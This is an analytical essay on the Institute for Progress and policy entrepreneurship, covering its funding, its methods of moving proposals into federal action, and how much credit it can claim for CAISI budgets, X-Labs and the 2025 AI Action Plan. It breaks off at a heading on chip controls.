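# The Institute for Progress and policy entrepreneurship as a model for AI policy work

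## What is the Institute for Progress, and what is policy entrepreneurship?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on American science, technology and infrastructure policy. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney launched it in January 2022. Its staff write narrow proposals that the federal government could carry out, often under powers it already holds, and take them to the officials who could act on them. This is usually called policy entrepreneurship, which means taking a specific policy idea from draft to adoption by finding who can act on it, when, and under what authority. The practice is decades older than IFP, and many people who do it have never worked at a think tank. IFP interests people in AI governance because it has applied the method to AI, with what its largest known funder calls exceptional success.

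### The founders and their argument

Both founders came from other think tanks. Watney held fellowships at the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center, which both favour free markets, and then became director of innovation policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Stapp also worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, where he directed technology policy, and the Institute for Progress' *Alec Stapp* page lists earlier posts at Mercatus, the Niskanen Center and the International Center for Law and Economics. Neither biography lists a job in government.

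The Institute for Progress launched with an essay in 2022. *Progress Is a Policy Choice* argued that productivity growth had been falling since the 1970s and that a simple subway extension in New York cost up to 15 times as much per kilometre as in other cities, even though new vaccines, geothermal power and AI models of molecular biology looked within reach. It attributed these problems to institutions. Over fifty years, it argued, the United States had added veto points at nearly every level of government, let polarisation raise the stakes of every dispute, and failed to invest in state capacity, meaning government's ability to carry out what it decides. The essay held that better policy could undo some of this. Government could remove rules that block new technology, fund research through grants, or reward results through prizes and advance market commitments, in which it promises to buy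 a product that does not exist yet.

The essay also sets out tactics. Stapp and Watney drew on what the writers Simon Bazelon and Matt Yglesias had named "Secret Congress", the idea that bills on subjects that get little press attention pass more easily because neither party has made them part of the culture war. The supposedly gridlocked 116th Congress (2019 to 2021) passed 233 substantive bills, nearly half of them in the two months after the election. The founders thought federal agencies mattered even more, since agencies make thousands of significant decisions a year on rules, spending and research with far less publicity. They reasoned that even a small chance of changing a trillion-dollar bill is worth a good deal of effort. The figures are evidence that Congress passes more than its reputation suggests, but not that a think tank can change what passes, which is harder to establish.

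The founders chose subjects using a test from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. An issue should be important, neglected, and tractable, which in Washington means politically feasible. High-skilled immigration passed this test because business groups were pressing for more H-1B visas, which tie a worker to one employer, while few people worked on visas that were more flexible and that the executive branch could expand by itself.

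The essay named three areas at launch: metascience (the study of how science is funded and organised, and how to improve it), immigration and biosecurity. AI was not among them, but it now falls under emerging technology, one of IFP's five current fields. The others are metascience, high-skilled immigration, biotechnology and infrastructure. An early version of Wikipedia's *Institute for Progress* article gave a staff of seven. Intellispect's *Institute for Progress* profile lists ten employees at the end of 2022, and Cause IQ's *Institute for Progress* profile, drawn from tax filings, lists 14 for 2023. The undated list on the Institute for Progress' *Team* page has 18 people besides the founders. Five work on technology, four on infrastructure, three on immigration, two on metascience and one on biotechnology, and the rest run the office or edit. That list predates Watney's departure in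 2026. Stapp is now the sole chief executive, and Tim Fist, who used to direct the technology work, is president.

### Windows and the people who wait for them

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of policy entrepreneurship in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. Kingdon wanted to know why an idea that has gone nowhere for years suddenly becomes law. In his account, problems, solutions and politics develop more or less separately. Problems come to officials' attention through a disaster, a statistic or a complaint. Solutions circulate among specialists, often long before anyone in power is looking for one. Politics changes with elections, new appointees and shifts in public mood. Occasionally the three line up and a change becomes possible for a short time, which Kingdon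 called a policy window. A policy entrepreneur is someone who invests time, reputation and sometimes money in joining a solution to a problem while the window is open.

Some windows are predictable, such as a yearly budget or a law that is due to expire, and others follow an unexpected crisis. The entrepreneur usually doesn't open either kind, which complicates any claim of credit. If a window opened because a new president wanted something done, a similar proposal from someone else might have been adopted.

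Thomas Kalil, who worked on science and technology policy in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, turned the idea into more practical guidance, notably in the essay "Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House". Kalil would ask people with a policy idea to imagine that the president had offered to call anyone on their behalf. Whom should the president call, and what should the president ask them to do? Many experts have no answer, because they can describe a problem in detail but don't know which official has the power to change it.

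Kalil later became chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors. Its guide, *Policy Entrepreneurship*, breaks the job into parts. The entrepreneur needs an agenda that specifies what should change, who must agree and how to tell whether it worked. Governments act through documents, so the entrepreneur must also identify the one that would put the decision into effect, such as a draft rule, a budget line, a presidential memorandum or a call for grant proposals. Somebody has to write that document, and a busy official is more likely to take up an idea that comes with a draft, its costs and answers to objections. The entrepreneur also needs allies, among whom the guide includes schedulers, chiefs of staff and "doers", people who will push a task through even when parts of it fall outside their job description. The State of the Union address, the president's budget and the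 defence authorisation bill come round every year, and a prepared entrepreneur works backwards from those deadlines.

One of the guide's cases, the reform of the American organ transplant system, did not involve IFP but follows Kingdon's pattern closely. Greg Segal, who founded a nonprofit called Organize, and Jennifer Erickson, a former White House official, wanted to end one contractor's decades-long hold on the national transplant network. Segal's team had data indicating that more than 28,000 organs a year went unrecovered. The campaign gained speed when they began to focus on kidneys first, because dialysis takes up about one percent of the federal budget and the fixes for kidney donation would help with every other organ too. Within a year or two, an executive order on kidney health included a presidential directive on organ donation. A critical report from the government's digital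 service followed, and then a bipartisan law that let the responsible agency hire several contractors. Segal and Erickson hardly changed their solution, but they attached it to a problem that officials were already dealing with.

Renaissance Philanthropy is less careful with another example. It credits "a small group of motivated individuals" with establishing ARPA-H, the federal agency for high-risk health research, through papers and technical help. But President Biden also asked Congress for the agency, and Congress funded it. The papers may have been decisive, or they may have shaped an agency that would have been created anyway. We can't tell which from the fact that the agency exists.

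A conventional think tank measures its success by counting reports, citations, press mentions and testimony. The Institute for Progress says on its team page that its staff "try not to count the stack of papers published" and aim instead for counterfactual policy impact, the difference between what government did and what it would have done without their work. They still write reports, but they also give agencies technical help and brief congressional staff. Counterfactual impact is a better goal than publishing many papers, but it is much harder to check, because nobody can observe what the government would have done otherwise, and the people best placed to guess are usually the ones who did the work.

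### How the federal government changes a policy

Congress can pass a law that creates new powers and agencies, which is usually the slowest route and the hardest to reverse. Congress also passes appropriations, the bills that let agencies spend money, and a programme that exists in law can sit idle for years if no appropriation pays for it. The president can sign an executive order telling agencies what to do. An order is quick, but it cannot grant a power that isn't in law, and the next president can revoke it. An agency can write a rule with the force of law. It normally publishes a draft in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, takes public comments, and then issues a final version that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. The International Entrepreneur Rule, which allows some foreign founders to stay in the country and build their companies, was made this way. An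 agency can also use existing authority, a power that current law already gives it, for example by issuing new guidance or running a grant programme differently. The founding essay gives the example of the America COMPETES Act, under which any agency head may authorise a prize competition of up to $50 million, and agencies had run about 1,000 competitions since 2010. The routes overlap, since executive orders and rules also rest on existing authority, so a policy entrepreneur needs to know whether the law already provides the necessary power.

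### Who pays for IFP

Most of IFP's traceable funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy describes its early help to IFP as "founding support". Its *Institute for Progress* grant page lists $2,215,000 over eighteen months from October 2021, before IFP's public launch. In 2023 it recommended three more grants totalling $9,341,660 over three years.

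Part of the second sum seems to have gone to IFP Action, a sister organisation. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists $7,800,000 for IFP itself on its *Institute for Progress* page. The remaining $1,541,660 exactly matches the 2023 revenue in Cause IQ's *Ifp Action* profile. IFP Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby far more freely than a charity.

Spread over three years, the 2023 grants come to about $3.1 million a year. IFP and IFP Action together spent about $3.3 million in 2023. Other donors gave as well, but Open Philanthropy's money alone could have covered nearly all of that spending. This is easy to miss in the 2024 figures. Impala's *Institute for Progress* profile lists revenue of just $1.1 million for that year, against a budget of $3.4 million, and its machine-written summary says that no single funder supplied half of the revenue. Most likely,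 IFP had booked the multi-year grant in 2023 and was still spending it.

As of July 2022, the EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* entry listed other early backers, including the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which gave $480,000. It also listed money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, from the grant programme Emergent Ventures, and from Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. IFP names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation as funders alongside Open Philanthropy, and the 2024 donors on Impala's list include the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Fidelity's charitable gift fund. In November 2025 the Giving Green Fund, a climate philanthropy, announced a planned grant for IFP's work on energy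 permits and transmission lines. Giving Green's *Institute for Progress* (2025) does not give the amount.

### The criticism of the funders

Since 2023 journalists and politicians have objected that donors close to effective altruism are steering American AI policy through groups they fund. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described several well-funded AI groups that had appeared within a few months, and warned lawmakers to listen to people outside "this bubble". Those groups include the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Americans for Responsible Innovation, but not IFP. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from the same month, focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service and on grants to established think tanks such as RAND. Horizon used Open Philanthropy's money to pay the salaries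 of AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that attention to speculative dangers would push aside harms that AI already causes, and that licensing rules would entrench the leading companies. Moskovitz had invested in one of those companies, Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive and said the organization funds many groups that don't share its worries about catastrophe.

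Conservatives later made a different complaint about the same money. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* tied Horizon's fellows to work on export controls, which govern what goods, including advanced AI chips, may be sold abroad and to whom. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) covers an attack by David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, who blamed public distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from effective altruist billionaires, Open Philanthropy above all. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied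 that a risk is no less real because some rich people believe in it. Neither Roytburg nor the second Examiner article mentions IFP.

Adelstein is right about the risk, though the reply doesn't settle who gets heard in Washington. The concern about dependence on one donor applies to IFP much better than the charge of doom-mongering, which fits badly because the founders set out to speed technology up "while safeguarding humanity's future". IFP does disclose some safeguards. It takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments, and most of its support is unrestricted, so donors don't choose the projects. But it can still accept money from individuals who made their fortunes in technology, and the donor list on its site doesn't say how much each gave.

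People also move between IFP and its main funder. Matt Clancy was a senior fellow at IFP while working for Open Philanthropy, and now runs Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund. In July 2026 Watney left IFP to become Coefficient Giving's managing director of public policy, overseeing its US AI policy work and Clancy's fund. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving praised IFP's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", but it had funded much of that work and had just hired one of the two people who built IFP's record.

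## How does the institute turn an idea into federal action?

The institute's staff work in five steps. They choose an issue, find the office that can act on it, draft something that office could use, take the draft directly to officials, and help carry out the decision. The order is looser in practice, since staff often revise the draft after an official objects.

### Choosing an issue and finding who can act

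The Institute for Progress applies its founders' test of importance, neglect and tractability to single projects as well as whole fields, and asks whether there is an opportunity to make progress right now. It gives the example of comprehensive immigration reform, which would change far more than clarifying what the executive branch can do with little-used visas. But Congress has failed to pass comprehensive reform for years and plenty of people already advocate for it, while clarifying the visa rules requires only a few officials to agree.

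The test favours whatever an official can change this year. But an issue that looks hopeless for decades may still matter more than anything else on the list, and another issue may be neglected because people tried to fix it and failed. Alec Stapp gives an example of an important issue that looks hard to change in IFP's *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy* (2024), a review of Jennifer Pahlka's book *Recoding America*. Agencies could process applications for long-distance power lines faster, but the lines cross many jurisdictions and need landowners' consent, so Stapp thinks Congress has to change the law. A group that worked only on what agencies can do alone would never pursue that change.

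Once staff have an issue, they need to know whose decision it is. Thomas Kalil, the former White House official who asks people whom the president should call, offers a second exercise for this in *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*. He imagines a laptop that makes any press release written on it come true. The user must write a headline, then state which organisation will take which action and for what purpose. "The government should take AI security seriously" fails because it doesn't name an office or an action.

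IFP looks for an office that already has the power to act. For example, IFP's October 2026 paper *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* argues that the federal government could use its existing authorities to double the lead by the end of 2027. But an agency may not use the power it has. Stapp cites a survey of large transport and energy projects from 2010 to 2018. Among the projects that needed a full environmental impact statement, opponents sued over 28 percent before construction. Agencies that expect lawsuits become slow and cautious, so a proposal needs a legal basis that the agency's lawyers will want to defend.

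If no authority exists, Stapp advises fitting the idea into a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill, a spending bill or an increase in the debt ceiling. This is partly because one party has held the presidency, the House and sixty Senate seats for only seven months since 1981. The approach can fail, as when Senator Joe Manchin tried to attach broad permitting reform to a spending bill and then to the defence bill, although the debt-ceiling deal of June 2023 included some smaller changes.

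### Drafting, persuading and staying

A usable draft names the actor, the legal basis, the cost and the timetable, and it is short. Todd Moss, a non-resident senior fellow at IFP and former State Department official, explains why brevity matters in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*. Moss used to write papers full of statistical tables at a think tank, but he never saw one in government. He got a steady stream of summaries, usually a page or less, with the minimum he needed to make a decision. Moss now runs the Energy for Growth Hub, where most of his policy work consists of one- or two-page memos, each written for a particular person and never published.

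Even a good memo fails if it answers a question that nobody in the office is asking. A one-page memo also has little room to explain doubts about a number, so an official may repeat the number without ever seeing the assumptions behind it.

IFP has its researchers do their own outreach, while many think tanks give a finished paper to a communications team to promote. Moss told Policy Unstuck that this handoff doesn't work, because the audience and format should shape the paper from the start. An author who attends the meeting can also answer an objection or change the proposal. Moss and a colleague, Ben Leo, once took Senator Bob Corker a plan for what became the US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries. Corker stood up in the first meeting and called it a terrible idea. They came back with answers, and by the third conversation the plan had changed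 a good deal and one of Corker's aides was suggesting improvements.

Meetings take time away from research, and an author who has argued for an idea for months may be slow to admit that it is bad. The results are also hard to check. Moss says publicity can permanently close off a contact and that he wants officials to treat the policy as their own, so much of the most effective work leaves no public trace. He also says the failure rate is "huge", which is easy to forget when think tanks mostly publish their successes.

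After the decision, somebody has to make the policy work. Pahlka's book gives an example from California, which Stapp retells. In 2014 voters reduced thefts of property worth less than $950 from felonies to misdemeanours, including for people already convicted. But criminal records don't show what the stolen property was worth, so those people had to search paper files for evidence. Two years later voters approved the clearing of some marijuana convictions, a change that software could handle, and a program has since found 144,000 eligible convictions. Someone who knew the records could have warned the people who drafted the 2014 measure. IFP can catch such problems when it gives agencies technical help, but a think tank can't hire an agency's staff or spend its budget, and IFP will also have the next policy window to attend to.

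### Flexible money and party politics

This way of working suits unrestricted grants. Nobody can promise a funder eighteen months ahead which issues officials will be ready to act on, and a project grant could leave staff finishing a report on a subject that officials have dropped. But a funder who hasn't paid for a particular result has less reason to check whether it happened.

In *The Think Tank New Breed (IFP + FAI)*, an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk, Schneider (2026) talked about these choices with Caleb Watney and with Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another Washington think tank. They discussed the faults of project-based funding and the case for having the person who writes a brief also promote it in Congress. Watney was still running IFP when the episode came out in April. He has since moved to IFP's main funder but kept a seat on IFP's board, according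 to IFP's *Caleb Watney* page.

Their organisations approach party politics differently. ChinaTalk writes that IFP "pulls the rope sideways" while FAI "builds a big tent on the right". In a tug-of-war, both teams resist a pull towards the other side, but hardly anyone is braced against a sideways pull. IFP looks for changes on which neither party has a settled position, and works with both parties. FAI tries to unite different kinds of conservatives behind its ideas.

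IFP's approach should survive a change of government better, and it suits technical subjects such as visa guidance or research grants. FAI's approach should give it closer allies and more trust when Republicans hold power, but less of both when they don't. Neither has an obvious advantage on AI. After Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks attacked AI donors close to effective altruism, a group that takes money from such donors can't count on every Republican seeing it as neutral, even if it calls itself cross-partisan. The two think tanks are also connected, as IFP lists Zachary Graves of FAI among its outside board members.

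### What tax law lets a charity do

In its call for outside proposals, IFP describes itself as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. Internal Revenue Service data reproduced on Impala's profile of IFP support this, showing it as tax-exempt and eligible for tax-deductible gifts.

A charity can lose its tax-exempt status if lobbying is a substantial part of its activities. The IRS defines lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation, which covers acts and bills in Congress, state legislatures and local councils, as well as votes to confirm nominees. It excludes "actions by executive, judicial, or administrative bodies". An IFP researcher who asks a senator's aide to support a bill is therefore lobbying, but one who asks the Commerce Department to achieve the same thing through a rule is not. Alliance for Justice's *Administrative Advocacy* explains that this is because an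 agency only interprets and applies a law that the legislature has already passed. Charities can therefore advocate to agencies as much as they like without endangering their tax status.

"Substantial" is vague, so since 1976 many charities have been able to choose a spending limit instead. Tax Notes describes the limit as a declining percentage of what a charity spends on its mission, so larger charities are allowed to spend a smaller share on lobbying. Charities may also hold educational meetings and hand out educational material on policy, so they can brief Congress without pushing a bill.

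This gives a charity with a small staff a reason to prefer agencies, but not to ignore Congress. IFP's sister organisation, IFP Action, can lobby more freely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Appropriations Playbook* (2026) recommends lobbying on spending bills in particular. These bills come up every year and almost always become law, and two committees make most of the decisions. Other bills are spread across 19 committees in the House and 15 in the Senate.

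### The price of a better-equipped CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced AI models. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI a long list of jobs, from testing foreign models for hidden backdoors to setting standards. IFP (2025) had sent officials its own ideas for the plan that March. In May 2026 Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis of IFP estimated that the jobs would cost at least $84 million a year. CAISI's current budget is about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

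Weinbaum and Tellis grouped the jobs into four areas and estimated the staff each would need, after talking to people at AI testing organisations and comparing CAISI with its British counterpart. They estimated the cost at $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running the tests and monitoring the field, $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry and foreign governments, and $3.5 million for bringing AI experts into government. These add up to $52 million, and support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing power account for the rest.

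The model sets every employee's salary at $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover other employment costs, which makes about $351,000 a person. IFP has elsewhere put the planned staff at 184, so staff cost about $65 million. Overheads add 10 percent, which brings this to $71 million. Contracts add 10 percent of that sum and computing adds 8 percent, which gives the total of $84 million.

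The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the headcount. Weinbaum and Tellis acknowledge that the flat salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers. The computing figure of roughly $5.7 million is weaker, because it is set at 8 percent of the other costs rather than calculated from the number and price of the tests CAISI would run. The word "mandate" is also too strong, since the Action Plan recommends these tasks but does not legally require them. A "limited" CAISI that ran basic tests and dropped many secondary tasks would cost $26 million.

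Others have reached similar figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the cost of an enlarged CAISI at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up with its own secure computing facilities. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, suggested $50 million to $100 million a year. The proposals differ in scope, but they make it unlikely that IFP's figure is wildly wrong.

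IFP lists several ways to get the money. Congress could raise CAISI's appropriation, or pass the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation to collect private money for NIST's work. The Commerce Department could act without a new law by moving money within NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 percent of it flexible. The department could also use its fund for one-off expenses. The president could request the full $84 million in the 2028 budget. Urging appropriators to vote for the increase would count as lobbying, while urging the Commerce Department to move the money would not. But any money moved within NIST would come out of other research, whose managers would presumably object.

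The president's budget for 2027 requested $27 million, almost exactly the price of the limited version, but officials prepared it before the estimate came out. In July IFP (2026) reported that Axios had cited the $84 million figure. A bipartisan discussion draft in the House would authorise $100 million a year, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*. The draft is not yet a formal bill, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. It is good news for people who want a larger CAISI, but it is weak evidence of IFP's influence because $100 million is also the top of the America First Policy Institute's range.

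### Twenty-three recommendations on automated AI research

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" AI systems that do AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded on 6 August with 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They call these measures "low-regret", meaning that each should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous. They also wanted measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, don't slow the spread of existing AI, don't penalise cautious companies or countries, and don't create a regulator prone to misuse.

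The recommendation on detecting diseases meets this standard most easily. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system that sequences all the genetic material in samples from travellers, wastewater and hospitals. It could find a pathogen that nobody was looking for, natural or engineered, so it would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. The difficulty is money, which would have to come from Congress or from the agency's other programmes.

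IFP also recommends prizes for technology that can verify how somebody is using AI chips without exposing their secrets. Rival companies or countries could use it to check that the others were keeping to an agreement. The legal basis is solid because the America COMPETES Act already covers such competitions and lets private donors pay for them. It is much less certain who would run them, because CAISI would head the competitions but the "AI Verification Consortium" that would launch them doesn't exist yet. IFP doesn't give a total for the prizes, though it notes that one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions.

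Fist and colleagues also want the White House to issue a classified national security memorandum ordering the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI to form a joint organisation focused on Chinese technology. This recommendation specifies the actors and even the document, as Kalil would advise, but it includes no cost estimate. If the White House signed such a memorandum, the public might never find out, and outsiders could not judge whether IFP had influenced it.

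The list depends heavily on a few institutions. Four recommendations in a row rely on the proposed consortium, and at least six give work to CAISI, which would struggle to do it on $15 million a year. Some recommendations go beyond existing authority. Fist and colleagues want AI companies to publish the documents that describe how their models should behave, for instance, which would take a new law. They also judge their recommendations to be "low-regret", but the tighter controls they propose on chipmaking equipment would reduce manufacturers' sales whatever happens to AI research.

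Fist, Khan and colleagues promoted the list themselves, as IFP's method requires, presenting it to general readers of the economics blog Noahpinion in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark (2026) called the recommendations "actionable" and thought adopting them would give governments more options. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the recommendations would affect.

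### The Launch Sequence

IFP also collects ideas from outsiders. In 2025 it invited scientists, engineers and other specialists to write 16 proposals for things that America should build before advanced AI arrives but that the market won't build fast enough. It called the collection *The Launch Sequence* and later opened it to proposals from anyone.

An applicant sends a pitch of 200 to 400 words that explains the problem, why companies won't solve it in time, and what to build. If IFP likes the pitch, it asks for an outline, and it helps the author turn a good outline into a plan of under 2,000 words. The plan is published 8 to 14 weeks after the pitch is accepted. IFP pays $10,000 for each published plan, and $1,000 to someone who supplies an idea that another author develops. It introduces authors to donors, officials and possible co-founders, and claims no ownership of the idea or any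 resulting company. Kalil and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, are on the advisory panel.

This changes the second step of the method, because the person who can say yes may now be a philanthropist. Going to a donor avoids many obstacles in Congress, although a donor can't change a law or run a federal programme. It also moves IFP closer to being a grantmaker. Herbie Bradley's proposal, "The Great Refactor", would use AI to rewrite insecure open-source software in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common security flaws. IFP lists Bradley's grants as a sign of the proposal's "real-world traction", but some of that money came from IFP.

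The rest of IFP's list of results is mixed. It includes a new fund to buy technical documents from biotechnology companies, a bill still being drafted, and a large science programme at the National Science Foundation. It also lists several authors who are "continuing to build" their projects at places such as RAND and the defence research agency DARPA, though some of them might well have done so without a $10,000 honorarium. Bradley's idea, meanwhile, reappears among the 23 recommendations as one way to protect American software before China develops models as good at hacking as the best American ones.

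## Which policy changes can it take credit for?

If a think tank makes enough proposals, some will become policy by chance. The White House received over 10,000 public comments while it prepared the 2025 AI Action Plan, according to Brookings (2025), and the Institute for Progress' *AI Action Plan Database* (2025) sorts more than 4,700 recommendations drawn from them. Almost anything in the finished plan was bound to match at least one submission.

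Four questions help distinguish influence from coincidence. Did IFP propose the measure first, or at least early? Does the official text match the proposal, especially in details that few others suggested? Do officials or independent reporters name IFP? Who else was pushing for the same thing? Rejected proposals are also evidence, because a list of successes doesn't show how often officials adopt what IFP proposes.

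### X-Labs

IFP's strongest claim to credit is in science funding. Most federal research money goes to university scientists for projects they have to describe in advance. In January 2022, the month it launched, IFP published Ben Reinhardt's essay "Fund Organizations, Not Projects". Caleb Watney developed the idea in *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, proposing 20 independent research organisations, or "X-Labs", by 2026. Each would get $10 million to $50 million a year from the existing budgets of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy. IFP published the collection in May 2025 with the Foundation for American Innovation, American Compass and the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation.

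The proposal had four types of award. X01 awards would support open-ended basic science, X02 awards would pay teams to build a particular tool or dataset, and X03 awards would go to organisations that find and fund other people's projects. X04 awards would be planning grants of $1 million to $3 million. The full awards would last seven years, and at most 70 percent of labs could win a second term. NSF's technology directorate could start immediately, because it already had "other transaction authority", a power to sign flexible agreements outside the normal grant rules.

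Watney adapted the plan for IFP's Launch Sequence in *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* in August 2025 and raised the number of labs to 25. On 12 December, NSF announced a programme called Tech Labs and asked for comments. *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the programme would pay teams $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years, using the same legal power. By the time NSF opened the first competition in May 2026, it had renamed the programme X-Labs. The first announcement had mentioned up to $1 billion over five years. NSF now promised $1.5 billion over ten, which lowered the yearly average from as much as $200 million to $150 million.

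The size of the awards, the legal power, the directorate and eventually the name all match Watney's proposal, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But NSF adopted only part of it. NSF chooses the topics, pays teams as they reach milestones, and wants technology that private investors can take over. This design is closest to the X02 awards, and Watney told Zhang that he would love to see the model applied to "more blue sky, basic research". NIH and the Department of Energy aren't part of the programme. With $150 million a year, NSF could run between three and 15 labs at once. Winners of the nine-month planning phase, which pays up to $1.5 million, would get full funding for two or three years, according to Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’*.

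IFP's claim that Watney's proposal "inspired" the programme leaves out several other people. In 2020 the scientists Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed focused research organisations, nonprofit teams that spend a few years building something a whole field needs. Marblestone's organisation, Convergent Research, has since launched ten of them with philanthropic money. In 2022 Congress gave NSF its new technology directorate. The White House endorsed the idea under its older name in July 2025, when the AI Action Plan recommended long-term agreements with "Focused-Research Organizations".

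In *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, Daniel Correa (2026) traces X-Labs to this earlier work but also writes that "some sharp policy thinking from Caleb Watney" nudged it along. Correa runs the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and championed the 2020 proposal, so he had little reason to exaggerate IFP's part. Rodriques called IFP's proposal "excellent" in FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*. NSF credits "emerging and established think tanks", among others, but names none of them.

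IFP also had unusually good access. Jennifer Woods, who helps university researchers find grants, wrote in Heterodox STEM that NSF and IFP had been partners since September 2023, when IFP agreed to design experiments on how NSF awards money. She also noted that IFP's recommendations appeared in the Wall Street Journal on the day NSF asked for comments on Tech Labs. IFP probably knew the announcement was coming. IFP most likely gave a ready-made design to an agency that already had the power, money and White House encouragement to try something similar.

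IFP has a weaker claim on legislation. On 10 December 2025, Representative Josh Harder introduced a bill to create X-Labs at NIH, using Watney's name for them. FYI's *Launching X-Labs for Breakthrough Science Act of 2025* (2025) lists one Republican co-sponsor and no action since the bill's introduction.

If IFP deserves credit for X-Labs, it also has to answer the programme's critics. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, told Physics World that the programme was a "terrible idea" that would take money from basic research. Physics World reported that other directorates could lose as much as 30 percent of their budgets. Correa replies that the money comes from the technology directorate and is about two percent of NSF's research budget. Pierre Azoulay, an MIT economist and non-resident senior fellow at IFP, doubts that government funding is the right way to expand independent labs. NSF had listed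 no awards by November 2026, and R&D World reported that the planning phase would start in December, so nobody knows yet whether the labs will produce better science.

### Data centres and the AI Action Plan

In its March 2025 submission on the Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (2025) proposed "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build clusters of AI computers that draw at least five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Federal land would suit these zones because local governments have less control there. Agencies would speed up environmental permits and use the Defense Production Act to give builders priority for turbines and transformers. In return, companies would protect their models against the best state-backed hackers. IFP reasoned that a company on its own would fall behind its rivals if it paid for such security, so the government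 had to make it worthwhile.

The July plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes much of the help for builders that IFP wanted, but doesn't require companies to improve their defences against hackers in return for land or permits. It directs agencies with a lot of land to find sites for data centres and power plants. As IFP had asked, it also encourages agencies to adopt one another's categorical exclusions, which exempt routine activities from a full environmental review. It doesn't create compute zones or an "AI Infrastructure Czar". The security conditions on new data centres mostly concern equipment from foreign adversaries, and separate standards would cover high-security centres for the military and intelligence agencies. In June 2026 IFP was still proposing "A Speed-for-Security Bargain for AI Data Centers", this time to the federal energy regulator.

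The submission also can't be the source of the idea of using federal land, because President Biden had already ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to look for federal sites for AI data centres in January 2025. IFP's earlier series on the subject, *Compute in America*, may have influenced that order. President Trump revoked it in July and signed another on data centre permits, one of three orders that Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) lists alongside the plan. Two presidents with very different politics wanted to use federal land for data centres, and so did the AI industry, so it's hard to isolate IFP's contribution.

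The plan matches IFP's proposals more closely on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. IFP suggested an effort as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, possibly run through defence agencies, with prizes and promises to buy successful methods. The plan gives the job to DARPA, with help from NSF and CAISI, but leaves out the prizes and the promises to buy.

IFP also had a connection to the plan's organising author, Dean Ball, who had written a chapter on critical minerals for the playbook, so he probably knew IFP's ideas. But he also had thousands of other submissions to draw on, and the plan leaves out the most distinctive parts of IFP's proposal.

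### Chip controls

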